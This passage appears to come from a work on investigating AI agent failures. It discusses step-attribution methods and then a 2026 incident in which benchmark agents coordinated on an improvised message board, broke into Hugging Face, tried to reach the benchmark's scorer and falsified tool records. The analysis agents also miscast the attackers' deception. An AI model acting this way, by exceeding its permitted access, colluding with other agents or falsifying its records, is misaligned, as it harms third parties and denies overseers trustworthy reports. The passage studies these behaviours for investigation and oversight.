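Step 2 accounts for 45 of the 60 points lost. A reader who blamed the failing test at step 4 would have picked a step that changed nothing.

Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each of 47 real failures by one agent. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps the models named. A human annotator did better, but the chance of success still did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps tested.

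The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because they were asked to find the first mistake, not the largest drop in the chance of success. The measurements are also noisy. Many rest on 16 restarts on each side of a step, and when the chance of success is near 50 per cent, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. A calculation from the recorded runs is harder to dismiss. It found that restarting the agent at the measured point raised its expected success rate from 44 to 57 per cent, while restarting at a model's label slightly lowered it.

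A less obvious weakness for investigators is that the method can miss the action that did the damage, because it compares each action with what the same agent usually does from that point. Suppose the coding agent always deletes an unused-looking folder when the disk is full, the folder contains the backup, and a run counts as successful only if the backup survives. The chance of success is already zero once the disk fills up, so the method measures no loss at the delete command. This correctly shows that the outcome was settled earlier, but the command still destroyed the backup.

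The measurement also requires a working copy of the agent and its environment. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 74 per cent of the runs they tried, and each completed run took 331 restarts on average. In a large incident, investigators may be unable to restart anything.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

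*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is an outside account of what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

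Most of the transcripts were too long to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and read selected passages themselves. This was an awkward choice because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were an unreleased research model. The analysis agents missed a lot of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code submission with a harmless-sounding label without making clear that it was deceptive.

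The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which a better log would have recorded. To estimate the missing times, the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced.

### How did the investigators infer a motive?

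They took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an analysis agent tag the reasons that each one expressed. An agent could have several:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the benchmark's automated scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
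| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The table alone supports this only weakly, since 97 and 89 are close. When the analysis agent chose one main motive for each attacker, it tagged about 60 per cent as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

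The order of events is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct answer for any of their tasks. They did not submit those answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many also had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. Agents in this position had little use for stolen answers but good reason to learn how the scorer would judge them.

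The agents' belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A log of commands alone would have made the attack look pointless or like ordinary theft. The chain of thought and the messages recorded the mistaken belief that explained it, much as the "stationary" predictions helped explain the Tempe crash.

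Investigators could have tested this explanation by telling fresh copies of the agents that the scorer did not read transcripts, then counting how many still joined the attack. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR could not query it. The finding on motive therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did, and written reasoning can omit what prompted an action.

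The incident also has no single decisive agent and step. One agent founded the main board. Another found working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first weakness that the agents exploited. A third then ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators. Removing the founder might have changed little, because other agents had started a different board five hours earlier. It would probably have been more useful for OpenAI to fix the conditions that all these agents shared, namely impossible tasks and a software store through which they could communicate.

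### Could the transcripts be trusted?

Agents had falsified tool records in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the stored transcripts afterwards. They caution that they might have missed more skilful falsification. Their first search for deception missed even these cases, which they found only on the third visit.

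The investigators checked the completeness of the data more directly by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. METR estimates that the set covers agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity itself. The rest is missing mainly because some transcripts end early and computer resets erased parts of others.

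### Access and independence

There are good reasons to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the transcripts. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chain of thought. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

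The strongest reply is that OpenAI widened the access when the investigators asked. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI's staff selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators traced messages to their authors, and the results suggested that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board, some of which METR already had. A report based on the smaller set would have left out the falsified records.

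This answers the objection about selective data fairly well, because the investigators tested the new set against the messages instead of relying on the company's account. The objection about scope remains, because METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation. METR relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical details of the break-in. Hugging Face's records are a useful check because they come from the victim. The company says it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts support this.

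OpenAI's public account covers a longer period. At the Black Hat security conference, it said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR had no transcripts from those later events, which could also have affected the evidence for the earlier ones. By 19 July, agents had gained access that could have let them change or delete messages on the board, and OpenAI made the copy that METR analysed on 20 July. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.
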